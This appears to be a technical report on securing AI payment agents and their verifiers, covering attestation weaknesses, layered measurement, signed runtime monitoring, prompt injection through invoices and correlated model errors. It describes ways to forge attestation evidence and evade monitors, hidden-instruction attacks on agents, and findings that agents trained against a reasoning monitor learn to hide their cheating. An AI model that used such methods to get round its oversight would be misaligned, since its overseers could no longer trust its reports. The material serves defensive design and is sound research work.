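Firmware updates can fix most flaws that attackers exploit through software. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so the bank can refuse machines that lack an update. An attacker can extract the root seed from EPYC Milan processors, which makes their reported version unreliable, so the bank's safest rule is to reject the whole generation.

Updates also take time to reach customers. AMD's corrected firmware for Mior is dated August, but the company planned to give server makers the platform update only in December, a month after the attack became public. Until then, a bank would have to suspend automatic payments from affected servers or accept the risk.

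If a key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate, and the bank's program must check the list of revoked certificates. But somebody has to notice the theft first. A key copied with an interposer still works normally in its original machine, and when the thief owns that machine, nobody else has a reason to look inside. Revocation also invalidates the evidence of honest customers on the same processor.

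### Proving where the machine is

Ordinary attestation identifies the software a machine runs but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies this limit as the cause of attacks that divert connections to another machine. But each processor has its own certificate, and Intel suggests that platform owners use these certificates to show which machines they control, and therefore how those machines are physically protected. A cloud provider could maintain the list of known machines, which also helps against relayed reports, and the bank could reject reports from any others.

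Such a list greatly reduces the number of keys that matter. If the bank accepts $N$ processors, and each key has an independent probability $p$ of being in a thief's hands, the chance that at least one usable key has leaked is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With an illustrative $p$ of one in a million, the chance is 63% for a million processors but 0.0004% for a list of four. The company can no longer use the old server in its basement to forge reports. The keys on the list should also be harder to steal, because the company has no access to those machines.

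The bank now depends on the cloud provider to keep the list accurate and the provider's staff honest. A list also doesn't help if the server is on the company's premises, since it would only show that the company has physical access to the processor.

### Seals and tamper-resistant chips

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a server, but only if a person inspects the seal. A tamper-responsive enclosure can erase the keys when someone opens it. To stop an interposer, the enclosure would have to contain the memory modules as well as the processor. The company also shouldn't close the enclosure itself, because it could install the interposer first. An auditor could inspect and seal the server before the verifier creates its signing key.

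TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes devices with a second layer of silicon that detects physical attacks. The chip won't start if someone removes this layer. AMD plans samples for the second half of 2027 and warns that tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof. The devices are adaptive chips for uses such as defence and financial technology, not server processors. A rule-based payment verifier might eventually run on one, but a verifier that needs a large GPU would not benefit.

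### Requiring two manufacturers to agree

The bank could require two verdict tokens for each transfer, one from a verifier on an Intel processor and one from a verifier on an AMD processor. A forger would then have to defeat both. Let $A$ mean that the forger can produce false Intel evidence and $B$ that they can produce false AMD evidence. The probability of a forged approval is

$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

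Suppose each of the two failures has a 1% probability on its own. The benefit depends on how much more likely the second becomes once the first has happened.

| Relation between the failures | $P(B \mid A)$ | Chance of a forged approval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Partly shared | 20% | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| Completely shared | 100% | 1%, or 1 in 100, the same as with one machine |

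Software flaws such as Mior and StackWarp are specific to AMD's design, so the two servers' failures may be close to independent if the hostile host has no physical access. Physical access makes them less independent. Battering RAM worked against both Intel and AMD products on DDR4 servers, and an owner of newer machines could combine DDRop on the Intel server with an unpatched flaw on the AMD one. If both servers are in the company's basement, the bank should assume a result near the bottom of the table.

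To get real benefit from the second manufacturer, the bank should ask for different operators to run the two machines, for instance two cloud providers that each supply a list of their processors. It must also require both tokens. If it accepted either one, the forger could attack the weaker machine, and in the independent case the chance of a forged approval would rise to 1.99%, nearly double that of a single machine. Requiring both makes the system less reliable. If each verifier is available 99.5% of the time and their outages are independent, both are available only 99.0% of the time, so the finance department would have to wait more often for a payment to go through.

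## Agents, tools and policies that change after they are measured

Even if nobody has broken the payment verifier's processor, a report signed on Thursday describes only the image that the platform loaded on Monday. Rowe (2016) points out in *Principles of Layered Attestation* that measurement can detect corruption but can't prevent it, so anyone who relies on a measurement has to worry about what has happened since. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) calls launch measurements limiting for full virtual machines, which keep loading kernels, drivers and programs while they run. Designs such as Omega assume that a component stays sound after it is checked.

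Agents make this assumption harder to defend. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes agents that run code, call outside tools, work through many steps without checking with a person, start other agents and, in some designs, keep memory across sessions. On Wednesday, an invoice agent might write a script to read one supplier's file format, load a currency converter and save a note that another supplier has changed banks. None of these was part of the agent on Monday. The company also edits the agent's prompt, switches to a newer model and adjusts its payment rules, perhaps several times a month.

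### What a hash can cover

A reference value can exist only for content that someone has approved in advance, which is possible for only some of the things that change.

| What changes | In the payment system | What a hash can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The verifier's program and libraries; scripts the agent writes | That a file is the one somebody reviewed | Nobody has reviewed a script that is a minute old |
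| Configuration | Spending limit, prompts, list of permitted tools | The exact settings | Whether the settings are sensible and up to date |
| Data | Invoices, purchase orders, the agent's notes | Which version a component used | Whether the contents are true |
| Learned state | Model weights, including later fine-tuning | Which weights the machine loaded | How the model will judge a particular invoice |

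The supplier list is data, but a person can approve each version, so the bank can treat it like configuration. The agent's memory is harder to treat this way because it can change payments without anyone's approval. For example, a note that a supplier's account number has changed can affect every later payment to that supplier, as a setting would. If the company hashes the memory each evening, it can show that nobody altered the note overnight, but the hash doesn't reveal that the note came from a forged invoice.

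Frequent updates also multiply the acceptable measurements. If a machine loads six components and each has three approved versions, a register that accumulates all their hashes can end up with any of $3^6 = 729$ acceptable values. A log with a separate entry for each component needs only 18 reference values. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a Linux subsystem that can keep such a log. The kernel hashes files when programs access them, records each path and hash, and extends the entry into a protected register. An appraiser recomputes the register's value from the log to confirm that nobody altered the log, then judges each entry separately. The appraiser can accept a range of versions and reject a library with a known flaw.

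### Measuring software while it runs

IMA depends on the kernel for hashing, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can leave out later entries, though they can't erase earlier ones. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) therefore gives the decision to a monitor at the most privileged level of an AMD confidential virtual machine.

Linux makes code executable mainly when it starts a program, loads a shared library, or changes ordinary memory into executable memory. In PS-UIE, the kernel interrupts each of these operations and sends a request to the monitor. The monitor hashes the code, looks up the hash in a signed policy, and allows or refuses the operation. It refuses to make memory executable if the memory isn't backed by a file. This blocks a common way of injecting code, but it would also break programs that compile code while running, including many JavaScript engines.

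The monitor records every decision in a log that it ties to a virtual security chip, and an appraiser can request the log with a nonce. The log helps against malware that removes itself after finishing its task, a threat described in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020). Such malware can escape an hourly check, but the log would still contain an entry from when it started.

PS-UIE also handles changes to the policy. Each signed policy package has a version number, and the monitor rejects any package older than the one it has, so the company can't quietly restore an earlier policy.

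The extra startup time depends mostly on the amount of code. Starting a 4-kilobyte program took 1.11 times as long with PS-UIE as without it, and starting a 1-megabyte program took 9.19 times as long. This would hardly affect a payment verifier that starts once a week, but an agent that launches hundreds of tools would be delayed at every launch.

Mao and Chang assume that the kernel faithfully reports every operation on these paths, so the design doesn't fully remove the kernel from the trusted computing base. Scripts are a more practical problem for agents. The policy can approve the Python interpreter like any other program, but the interpreter reads scripts as data, so when the invoice agent runs its forty-line script, the monitor checks only the interpreter. PS-UIE therefore suits a fixed verifier much better than an agent that writes its own tools.

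Hashing files also misses attacks that change no file. A flaw in the invoice parser might let an attacker run the verifier's existing instructions in an order the programmer never intended. Detecting this requires observing the program as it runs, and switching constantly to a separate process is slow. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes ARA, a system that puts the observer inside the application's own memory space. ARA uses a new Arm processor feature that assigns memory pages to protected groups. The program can switch between groups by writing to one register, without calling the kernel.

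ARA starts before the application, checks that the application contains no instruction that could change the register, sets up the protection, and only then hands over control. The phone's normal attestation covers ARA's code, so a remote party can learn that this setup took place. For frequent measurements, ARA's overhead was roughly 30 to 55 times lower than that of an observer in a separate process. Joia Neto and colleagues still trust the kernel once the platform has checked it.

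Watching the order of instructions would help with a rule-based verifier, but it would reveal much less about a language model, which performs largely the same calculations whether it answers "approve" or "reject".

### Measuring from the bottom up

A program that measures the verifier may be compromised, and so may the program that measures the measurer. Research on layered attestation concerns what an appraiser can conclude from such a chain. *Attestation* (Guttman, Herzog and colleagues, 2008), a MITRE report whose contributors include George Coker of the US National Security Agency, sets out five principles.

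- Evidence should be fresh and reflect the running system, not only the images on disk.
- Measurement tools should be able to reach the target's whole internal state.
- The target should control which measurements each appraiser receives.
- The meaning of each claim should be explicit, so that an appraiser can combine several claims.
- The attestation mechanism should give the appraiser evidence that it is itself trustworthy.

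These principles can conflict. The bank would like to see everything on the verifier's machine, but the company has good reason not to disclose an unpatched flaw. Guttman and colleagues suggest that frequent attestations can ease this conflict, because a limited measurement may justify trust for the next 15 minutes but not for a day.

Rowe proved what an appraiser gains by measuring in the right order. For a target $t$, let $D_1(t)$ contain the components that measure $t$, together with those that these measurers need in order to run correctly, such as the kernel. Let $D_2(t)$ contain the components on which the measurements of $D_1(t)$ depend in the same way. Suppose the system measures everything in $D_1(t)$ before $t$, and all results look good. If $t$ was nevertheless corrupt at its measurement, then the attacker must have done at least one of two things:

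1. corrupted a component in $D_1(t)$ after that component's own measurement and before the measurement of $t$;
2. corrupted a component in $D_2(t)$ at some earlier time.

Rowe calls this theorem "recent or deep" because the attacker has to work within a short interval or break into a deeper layer, which designers usually protect better.

#### One sequence in two orders

Rowe's example of a company network that admits a computer only after a virus scan also applies to the payment verifier. A scanner inspects the verifier, one small checker inspects the scanner, and another inspects the kernel. The firmware measured both checkers at startup. For the verifier, $D_1$ consists of the scanner and the kernel, and $D_2$ consists of the two checkers.

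Suppose an attacker corrupts the verifier on Tuesday night and also corrupts the scanner so that the scanner will report no problem. The bank asks for evidence at 10:00 on Wednesday.

| Time | From the bottom up | In the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:01 | The checkers inspect the kernel and the scanner, and detect the corrupted scanner | The corrupted scanner inspects the verifier and reports no problem |
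| Between the checks | | The attacker restores the scanner |
| 10:00:02 | The scanner inspects the verifier | The checkers inspect the kernel and the scanner, and find nothing wrong |

If the measurements run in the wrong order, the attacker can prepare everything the night before and then only has to clean up quickly, which Rowe suggests may be easier than a fresh attack. With the correct order, an attacker who wants every measurement to pass must either leave the scanner intact until its check and corrupt it within the next second, do the same to the kernel, or have corrupted a checker earlier.

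The bank also needs to know that the measurements happened in this order. If all components write to one shared register, a corrupted scanner can add entries that appear to come from the checkers. Rowe's solution requires each component to have a register that only it can extend. Physical security chips typically have only 24 registers and distinguish only five groups of writers, but a virtual chip could provide many more.

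Evidence can also change after a correct measurement. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) analyses which components could remove signs of corruption from a result on its way to the appraiser. If the scanner's result passes through the verifier unsigned, a corrupted verifier can replace "modified" with "unchanged". The paper gives a procedure, checked in the proof assistant Coq, that rewrites an attestation protocol to leave as few opportunities for tampering as possible.

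Rowe's theorem assumes that an honest measurer running in a clean environment always recognises a corrupted target. He admits that real tools are less reliable. A hash may flag a harmless change, and a tool that examines only some of a program's memory may miss an attack. The assumption is especially doubtful for a model's weights, because nobody knows how to read them.

### How many actions can pass first

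Repeated measurement limits how long a lasting corruption can go unnoticed. If the system measures again every $T$ seconds, takes $L$ seconds to detect and stop a problem, and can perform $r$ actions a second, then an attacker who strikes just after a measurement can complete up to

$$r(T + L)$$

actions. With $T = 60$, $L = 0.5$ and $r = 2$, this is $2 \times 60.5 = 121$. If each action is a transfer at the verifier's limit of 50,000 euros, the company could lose about 6 million. An attacker who strikes at a random moment has half the interval on average, or 61 actions.

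Measuring every second instead of every minute reduces the maximum from 121 to 3. But Omega's developers needed 15.6 seconds to attest a language model, more than a quarter of a 60-second interval. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, a paper on small embedded devices, warns that constant self-measurement can leave too little processor time for a device's normal work.

The bank can reduce $r$ more easily. Here $r$ is the fastest rate the bank will accept, since a hijacked agent could send transfers faster than the company usually does. With a limit of one transfer a minute, the maximum at $T = 60$ falls from 121 to about 1. A company with 300 invoices a day could still pay them all in five hours, within a working day.

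The bank could also hold each transfer until it receives a good measurement taken after the approval. At these settings, the hold would last at most about a minute. None of the 121 transfers would go through, provided the measurement catches the corruption. An attacker who restores the verifier before that measurement defeats this rule unless the evidence includes a log of what ran between measurements.

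### Watching behaviour instead of hashing code

*Attestation is All You Need* proposes checking what the agent does, because a hash reveals little about a script, a prompt or a memory. Its system for shared research computers, AEGIS, comes mainly from Texas Tech University and is unrelated to the relay of the same name by Xie and colleagues.

Texas Tech's AEGIS assigns each agent a profile of permitted behaviour that covers files, network addresses, tools, running time and the exchange of data with other agents. A person can write the profile, or a language model can derive it from the task. A probe in the Linux kernel records six kinds of system calls, including those that open files, connect to servers and start programs. Once a second, a collector signs a bundle containing the agent's recent accesses, the amount of data it has moved and a hash of its process state. A central program compares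 the bundle with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files, or suspend or end its job.

The researchers implemented four attacks.

- Hidden instructions in a shared data file.
- Hidden instructions in a temporary folder on a shared machine.
- A compromised tool.
- Two agents that pass data to each other and smuggle it out.

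The system caught all four attacks in each of three trials on real hardware. The median delay was about 0.5 seconds because each attack began halfway through the one-second interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay rose to 5 seconds. The central program used 0.039% of the processor's time at the one-second interval, but the kernel probe added 28.3% to the running time of a stress test that only read files.

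The detection rates need more caution because they are based on only four attacks, which the researchers chose themselves. In a simulated version of the tests, the constraints and other checks caught three of the four attacks (75%). Adding signatures, which are text patterns from known hidden instructions, raised the rate to 100%. Even if the four attacks were a random sample of all attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. When the researchers switched off one of four specialised checks, exactly one matching attack got through, which suggests that they had designed the attacks and checks with each other in mind.

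On the same four attacks, a network leak detector, a file audit and a strict sandbox each caught two. A method that analysed each agent separately caught none. These comparisons support the design's main idea of combining several kinds of evidence, including evidence about how agents interact. The system raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, which is also a small sample.

Detection after the fact is a serious limitation for payments. At two actions a second, about two transfers could go through before the next bundle, and more could follow while the system suspends the job, a period the measured delays don't include. A verifier can stop the first transfer if the bank requires its approval.

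#### Is this attestation?

Guttman and colleagues define attestation broadly, as making a claim about a target by giving an appraiser evidence for it. Signed bundles of system calls fit that definition, and they satisfy the principle of fresh evidence far better than a hash taken much earlier.

The signed records of system calls don't satisfy the principle of a trustworthy mechanism if the bank distrusts the company. *Attestation is All You Need* assumes that the attacker starts without root access (an administrator's unrestricted control) and that the kernel, collector and scheduler are trustworthy. It describes no hardware that would let an outsider confirm that any of the three can be trusted. The company's administrator, or an agent that gained root access, could stop the probe, invent an hour of harmless system calls and have the collector sign them.

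Texas Tech's AEGIS is therefore better described as signed runtime monitoring. It can help an organisation supervise its own agents, but the bank would again have to accept the company's word. If the company ran the monitored agent and its collector in an attested machine with a reviewed kernel, the bank would have better evidence, though that evidence would still depend on the kernel staying intact.

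### Approving new versions

Some changes are necessary. If somebody finds the flaw in the invoice parser on Wednesday, the company should install a corrected verifier quickly. The new image has a different measurement, so the bank will reject it until the bank has a new reference value.

The audit firm's build is reproducible, meaning it produces the same image every time, so the bank can ask a second firm to repeat the build and confirm the new measurement.

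Outsiders can't rebuild a verifier whose source code is secret, so Imamura combines two certificates. In the first, an attested builder certifies that source code with hash $h_S$ produced an image with measurement $m_B$. In the second, an attested audit program certifies that code with the same $h_S$ passed particular automated tests. The bank confirms that both certificates contain the same $h_S$ and the same hash of the build settings, and that $m_B$ equals the measurement in the running verifier's report. The builder and the audit program must be open to inspection.

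A prototype ran a security scanner for Python code inside an Intel enclave. An automated audit like this could run on every update, whereas a person might need days to read the code. But a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favourable results, so the bank must specify the required tests in advance. Passing a simple scanner is also much weaker evidence than passing a careful review.

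#### Public logs and Private Cloud Compute

As with Xie and colleagues' relay, a public append-only log of releases can keep the company from quietly giving one customer a different version. The log's entries form a Merkle tree, like the supplier list's, and the log's operator publishes the signed root. To show that a release is in a log of a million entries, the company sends 20 hashes. Another short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. The bank accepts only measurements in the log, and anyone can examine what the company has released. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare roots.

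Apple uses a log of this kind for Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's published design, the company logs the measurements of every production release and makes the software images available to researchers. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in the log. Apple also restricts changes after startup. A server runs only code from a signed list that nobody can extend while the server is running, and programs can't generate new executable code.

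This approach closes much of the gap between loading and use but reduces flexibility. It suits a service that answers requests with fixed software, and it would also suit the payment verifier. An agent that writes its own native programs couldn't work under the same restrictions. Researchers still have to find the flaws in each logged release, and Apple has published source code for only some components. Users also have to trust Apple to design the processors, write the software and operate the service.

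The payment company could adopt the log without combining the roles in this way. The audit firm would sign each release of the verifier, and the bank would accept any release that has this signature and appears in the log. A correction could then take effect within hours, without a new agreement between the company and the bank.

The bank must also stop accepting old releases. The version with the faulty parser has a valid signature and a permanent entry in the log, so the company could reinstall it, by mistake or on purpose, and every other check would succeed. The bank might give the company 48 hours to update and then delete the old measurement from its list. Until then, an attacker who knows the flaw can still exploit it on any verifier that the company hasn't updated.

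## Influence through the verifier's inputs and through shared models

Suppose every protection described so far works, so the approved verifier runs on uncompromised hardware, its reference value is current, and the bank rejects any transfer without a verdict token. The verifier still reads a request the agent wrote and an invoice the agent selected. If the verifier accepts a forged invoice, the bank receives a genuine token for a fraudulent payment. Stronger isolation can't prevent this, because the verifier needs input from the agent to do its job.

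The verifier can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive it. If its language model accepts the same false invoices as the agent's model, the verifier's check adds little, however well the hardware separates the two.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the classical definition of complete separation, which they called noninterference. One party does not interfere with another if the other would see exactly the same things had the first party never done anything. Let $w$ be the sequence of all inputs to the system, let $\text{purge}_A(w)$ be the same sequence without the agent's inputs, and let $\text{out}(w)$ be what the verifier reports. The agent does not interfere with the verifier if, for every $w$,

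$$\text{out}(w) = \text{out}(\text{purge}_A(w))$$

The condition for seL4 given earlier applies this idea to single steps of a kernel. It suits two customers who share a machine and don't need to interact, but a useful verifier has to violate it, because without the agent's request for 48,200 euros there is nothing to approve. A verifier that satisfies the equation must treat a genuine invoice and a forged one from the agent alike.

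Each verdict also gives the agent information about the verifier's secrets. Suppose the verifier sends every invoice above a secret threshold to a person, and the threshold is a whole number of euros up to 50,000. An agent that can submit unlimited test invoices can find the threshold in 16 attempts by halving the range each time. The company can limit the number of attempts, but it can't hide the verdict from an agent that has to act on it.

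### Relative integrity

A more useful criterion must separate the influence a task requires from the influence an attacker adds. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) does this by comparing the real system with a reference system. For an agent, the reference system follows the same plan but uses a model that reads untrusted content as data and never obeys instructions in it. The real agent has relative integrity if an attacker can make it do only what the attacker could also make the reference system do.

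The definition describes each run $\tau$ by a list $TE(\tau)$ of the trusted inputs and the effects, in the order in which they occurred. Trusted inputs include the user's task, and effects include payments, sent messages and deletions. The invoice is untrusted, so it does not appear in the list. $T(\tau)$ contains the trusted inputs alone. For any two runs $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ of the real system,

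$$T(\tau_1) = T(\tau_2) \,\wedge\, TE(\tau_1) \neq TE(\tau_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists\, \rho_1, \rho_2 :\; TE(\rho_1) = TE(\tau_1) \,\wedge\, TE(\rho_2) = TE(\tau_2)$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are runs of the reference from matching starting states. If two runs received the same trusted inputs and still behaved differently, something else made the difference, and usually that is the attacker's content. The reference must then be able to reproduce both behaviours, though it may read a different invoice to do so.

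In Dongol's main example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The reference makes one payment, to the payee and for the amount on the invoice. The table shows four invoices and an agent that follows any instructions in them.

| Invoice | What the agent does | Could the reference do it? | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary invoice | Pays Bob | Yes | Holds |
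| Tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Yes, if an invoice names Mallory as payee | Holds |
| Tells the agent to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Pays twice | No, the reference pays only once | Fails |
| Tells the agent to delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays Bob and deletes the email | No, the reference deletes nothing | Fails |

The criterion accepts the payment to Mallory because an attacker who can write the invoice could have put Mallory in the payee field, and the reference would have paid her too. The weakness is that the plan pays whoever the invoice names, and it can be fixed by changing the plan, for instance to pay only known contacts.

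The order of events also matters. If an attacker delays a payment until after the user has typed "cancel", the run has the same inputs and effects as an ordinary one, but in a different order. A reference that makes no payment after a cancellation can't reproduce that order, so relative integrity fails.

#### What the proofs cover

Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check all the definitions and theorems. The development is more than 22,000 lines long and includes models of five published attacks and their repairs. One theorem concerns a monitor that withdraws tools from an agent as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. If the monitor withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could call, and no trusted input restores them, the agent has relative integrity whatever its plan is and whichever instructions its model follows.

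That guarantee can prevent the agent from doing legitimate work. In a case from the AgentDojo benchmark, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker too. Withdrawing the payment tool stops the attack, but it also stops the agent from making the legitimate payment. A list of permitted payees allows that payment and blocks payments to accounts outside the list, but a hidden instruction can still make the agent pay a listed supplier twice. The payment verifier would catch the duplicate by checking its record of paid invoices.

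The criterion leaves out several kinds of harm.

- It ignores misbehaviour that doesn't depend on the attacker. An agent that pays both Bob and Mallory whatever the invoice says has a bug, and relative integrity accepts it.
- It accepts any attack that works equally well on the reference.
- It doesn't cover refusal of service, side channels or the exact timing of effects.
- It assumes that the plan, the monitor and the user's own inputs are trustworthy.

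The proofs also concern simplified models of the attacked products. They don't show that the products' actual code has the same properties.

#### Extending the idea to a verifier

Dongol applies relative integrity to agents under prompt injection and to programs divided between an enclave and an untrusted host. He doesn't consider a verifier that checks an agent, so extending the criterion to that case is unproven. The agent would take the attacker's role, the supplier list and purchase orders would be trusted inputs, and approvals would be effects. The reference would be a verifier that reads the same documents but never follows instructions in them. The real verifier would have relative integrity if the agent could obtain only approvals that the reference would also give for some submission.

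The value of this guarantee depends on the reference. If the reference compares every transfer with a purchase order, the agent can obtain approvals only for payments that match an order. If it checks only whether an invoice looks genuine, some convincing invoice probably exists for almost any payee, and a verifier that approves nearly everything would still meet the criterion. The bank would have to read the reference's rules to know what a proof guarantees.

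Letting a language model make the comparison is also dangerous. In Tensor Trust, an online game, players protect an account with a written prompt that contains a secret access code. Dongol replayed recorded answers from the game and found that the input "[correct password]" had opened 43 accounts, which used 36 different codes. Relative integrity doesn't detect this, because each account would also open for someone who typed its code. A stricter property, relative robustness, does detect it, because it requires the same runs of the reference to reproduce both what the system did and what it revealed. No single input could obtain the secrets behind all 43 accounts from a reference that actually compares codes. The problem can be fixed by having ordinary program code compare the input with the access code. The payment verifier should likewise use program code to compare account numbers.

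### Narrowing the channel

#### Fixed fields instead of text

The verifier could accept only a supplier, an amount and an order number instead of free text. With 2,048 listed suppliers and amounts in cents up to 50,000 euros, a request selects one of about 10 billion combinations of supplier and amount. This is 33 bits, about as much as four characters of text, which is too little to make an argument to a language model. The order number adds a little more information, but the verifier can reject any number that isn't in the company's records.

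The agent can still choose the wrong supplier from the list, and it may have misread the invoice. A verifier that never sees the invoice can't detect suspicious wording in it. As a compromise, a separate model without tools could read the invoice and fill in the fields, and code could compare them with the purchase order. A forged invoice might make that model fill in a false account number, but the comparison would reject it.

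Dongol's survey of common defences supports strict formats. Marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it gives no guarantee, because the model may obey it anyway. Asking the user to approve a tool also fails, since a hidden instruction can trigger a call that uses up the approval. Approval of one exact call has relative integrity in his model, provided the agent doesn't obey hidden instructions forever. The verdict token follows the same principle by tying each approval to one payee and one amount.

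#### Withholding the agent's reasoning

An agent's explanation is often the most persuasive part of its request. For example, the agent may claim that it has already phoned the supplier about the new account number, and the verifier may accept the claim. The verifier can avoid relying on such claims by judging the transfer and the documents without the explanation.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes such a rule for agents that write software. The verifier doesn't see the building agent's conversation, reasoning or tests. It must write its own tests from the specification and freeze them before it can read the program and add more. The builder receives examples of failures but never the verifier's tests, so it can't write code just to pass them.

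In a preregistered study, researchers planted 46 faults in three programs. A verifier that started with a fresh context found more of the faults than the builder's own tests did (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). In rare cases, it demanded behaviour that the specification didn't require. The result favours a separate tester, but because the comparison was with the builder's tests, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from hiding the builder's reasoning from the verifier.

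Withholding the agent's reasoning from the verifier may remove the clearest evidence of a problem. Suppose the invoice agent writes, "This account isn't in our records, but the invoice is urgent, so I'll update the records first." A verifier that sees only the transfer and the updated records will find that they match. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that a monitor caught more cheating by coding agents when it could read their reasoning than when it saw only their actions. The paper also reports that training an agent against such a monitor could teach the agent to cheat without mentioning its intention.

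The company could use both methods in a fixed order, borrowing the frozen first phase from Sion and April. The verifier would first reach a verdict without seeing the agent's reasoning. A second check would then examine the reasoning and could turn an approval into a rejection, but never the reverse. A persuasive explanation therefore could not rescue a rejected payment, though a careless remark could get an approved one rejected. An agent might also write alarming reasoning to block an honest payment, but it could already do that by not requesting the payment.

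The record of what the agent did can expose a false explanation if the verifier checks it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a test of this that uses pairs of nearly identical records. In one kind of pair, the agent says it made a call, but only one of the two records contains the successful call. Other pairs replace a successful result with an error, or move the call to a point after the agent's final reply. A verifier's score is its detection rate on the faulty versions minus its false-alarm rate on the intact ones, averaged over 13 kinds of edit. A verifier that rejects everything therefore scores zero, as does one that accepts everything the agent says.

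#### Letting the verifier look for itself

The verifier can avoid relying on the agent's account by observing the outcome directly. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a system called TaskVM for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. A task consists of a desired state and a list of facts that must stay as they are. When the agent reports that it has finished, a separate verifier examines fresh screenshots without seeing the agent's reasoning. The task counts as complete only if

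$$(S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{desired}}) \,\wedge\, (S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{preserve}})$$

where $\models$ means that the observed state satisfies the requirements. For the invoice agent, the desired state might be one payment to the supplier, and the preserved facts might be the account numbers of all suppliers. An agent that changed an account number before paying would fail the second condition. The verifier also requires evidence that the agent made the change, so the agent can't take credit for something that was already true.

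TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from screenshots and 17 for an agent that planned first. On average, TaskVM met 87.0% of the requirements that applied to each task, and the direct agent met 76.1%. Many of the direct agent's failures came from stopping before a web page had saved its changes. TaskVM took 19,960 seconds in total, about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent.

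A difference of three tasks out of 36 could easily be chance, and TaskVM differs from the other agents in much more than its verifier. The design is still sensible, particularly because agents so often report success too early. However, Yang and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for every role in these tests, and they acknowledge that the roles can make the same errors even when their conversations are separate. They also point out that what appears on a screen doesn't prove that an action went through. For example, a booking page may show a new date even though the airline never processed the change.

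Checking a payment after it has been made is too late to prevent a loss, so the verifier should gather its evidence beforehand. It should fetch the invoice from the mailbox and the purchase order from the purchasing system instead of accepting the agent's copies. The agent then can't alter the documents on the way to the verifier. But the supplier still writes the invoice, and an agent with permission to edit purchase orders can falsify one before the verifier fetches it.

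### When both models make the same mistake

A verifier with good evidence and a separate role can still judge badly. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark that assigns planning, execution and verification to different agents and enforces the division, measured how often verifiers accepted work they should have rejected. The false-accept rate was 49.4% when they gave a verdict, or 22.3% counting the 942 cases with no verdict. The bank makes no payment without a verdict, so the lower rate applies, but it is still too high for automatic transfers. Some verifiers also edited the work instead of judging it.

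How much a verifier helps depends on which cases it misses, just as the benefit of a second manufacturer's processor depends on how often both processors fail together. Suppose the agent prepares a harmful transfer in 2% of tasks, and the verifier missed 10% of the fraudulent invoices in its vendor's tests. If it missed the same share of the agent's harmful transfers, 0.2% of tasks would end in a harmful payment. That share may not apply, because the vendor invented the test invoices, while the agent's harmful transfers are errors that its own model accepted. If the verifier's model would accept half of them too, the rate rises to 1%. A company with 300 invoices a day would then make 15 harmful payments in a five-day week instead of three.

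A verifier that runs on the same model as the agent may miss the agent's errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when somebody else presented them. A vendor should therefore test a verifier on errors that the agent actually makes.

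#### How alike different models are

A natural remedy is to use a model from another company, though different models can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% by chance.

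Two models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after allowing for differences such as accuracy. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. So using models from different companies helps somewhat, but choosing two highly accurate ones may cancel the benefit.

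Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity corrects for agreement that accuracy alone would produce. In its simplest form, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would match on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of questions. If they actually match on 91%, then $\kappa = 0.5$. The measure that the researchers used also considers which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

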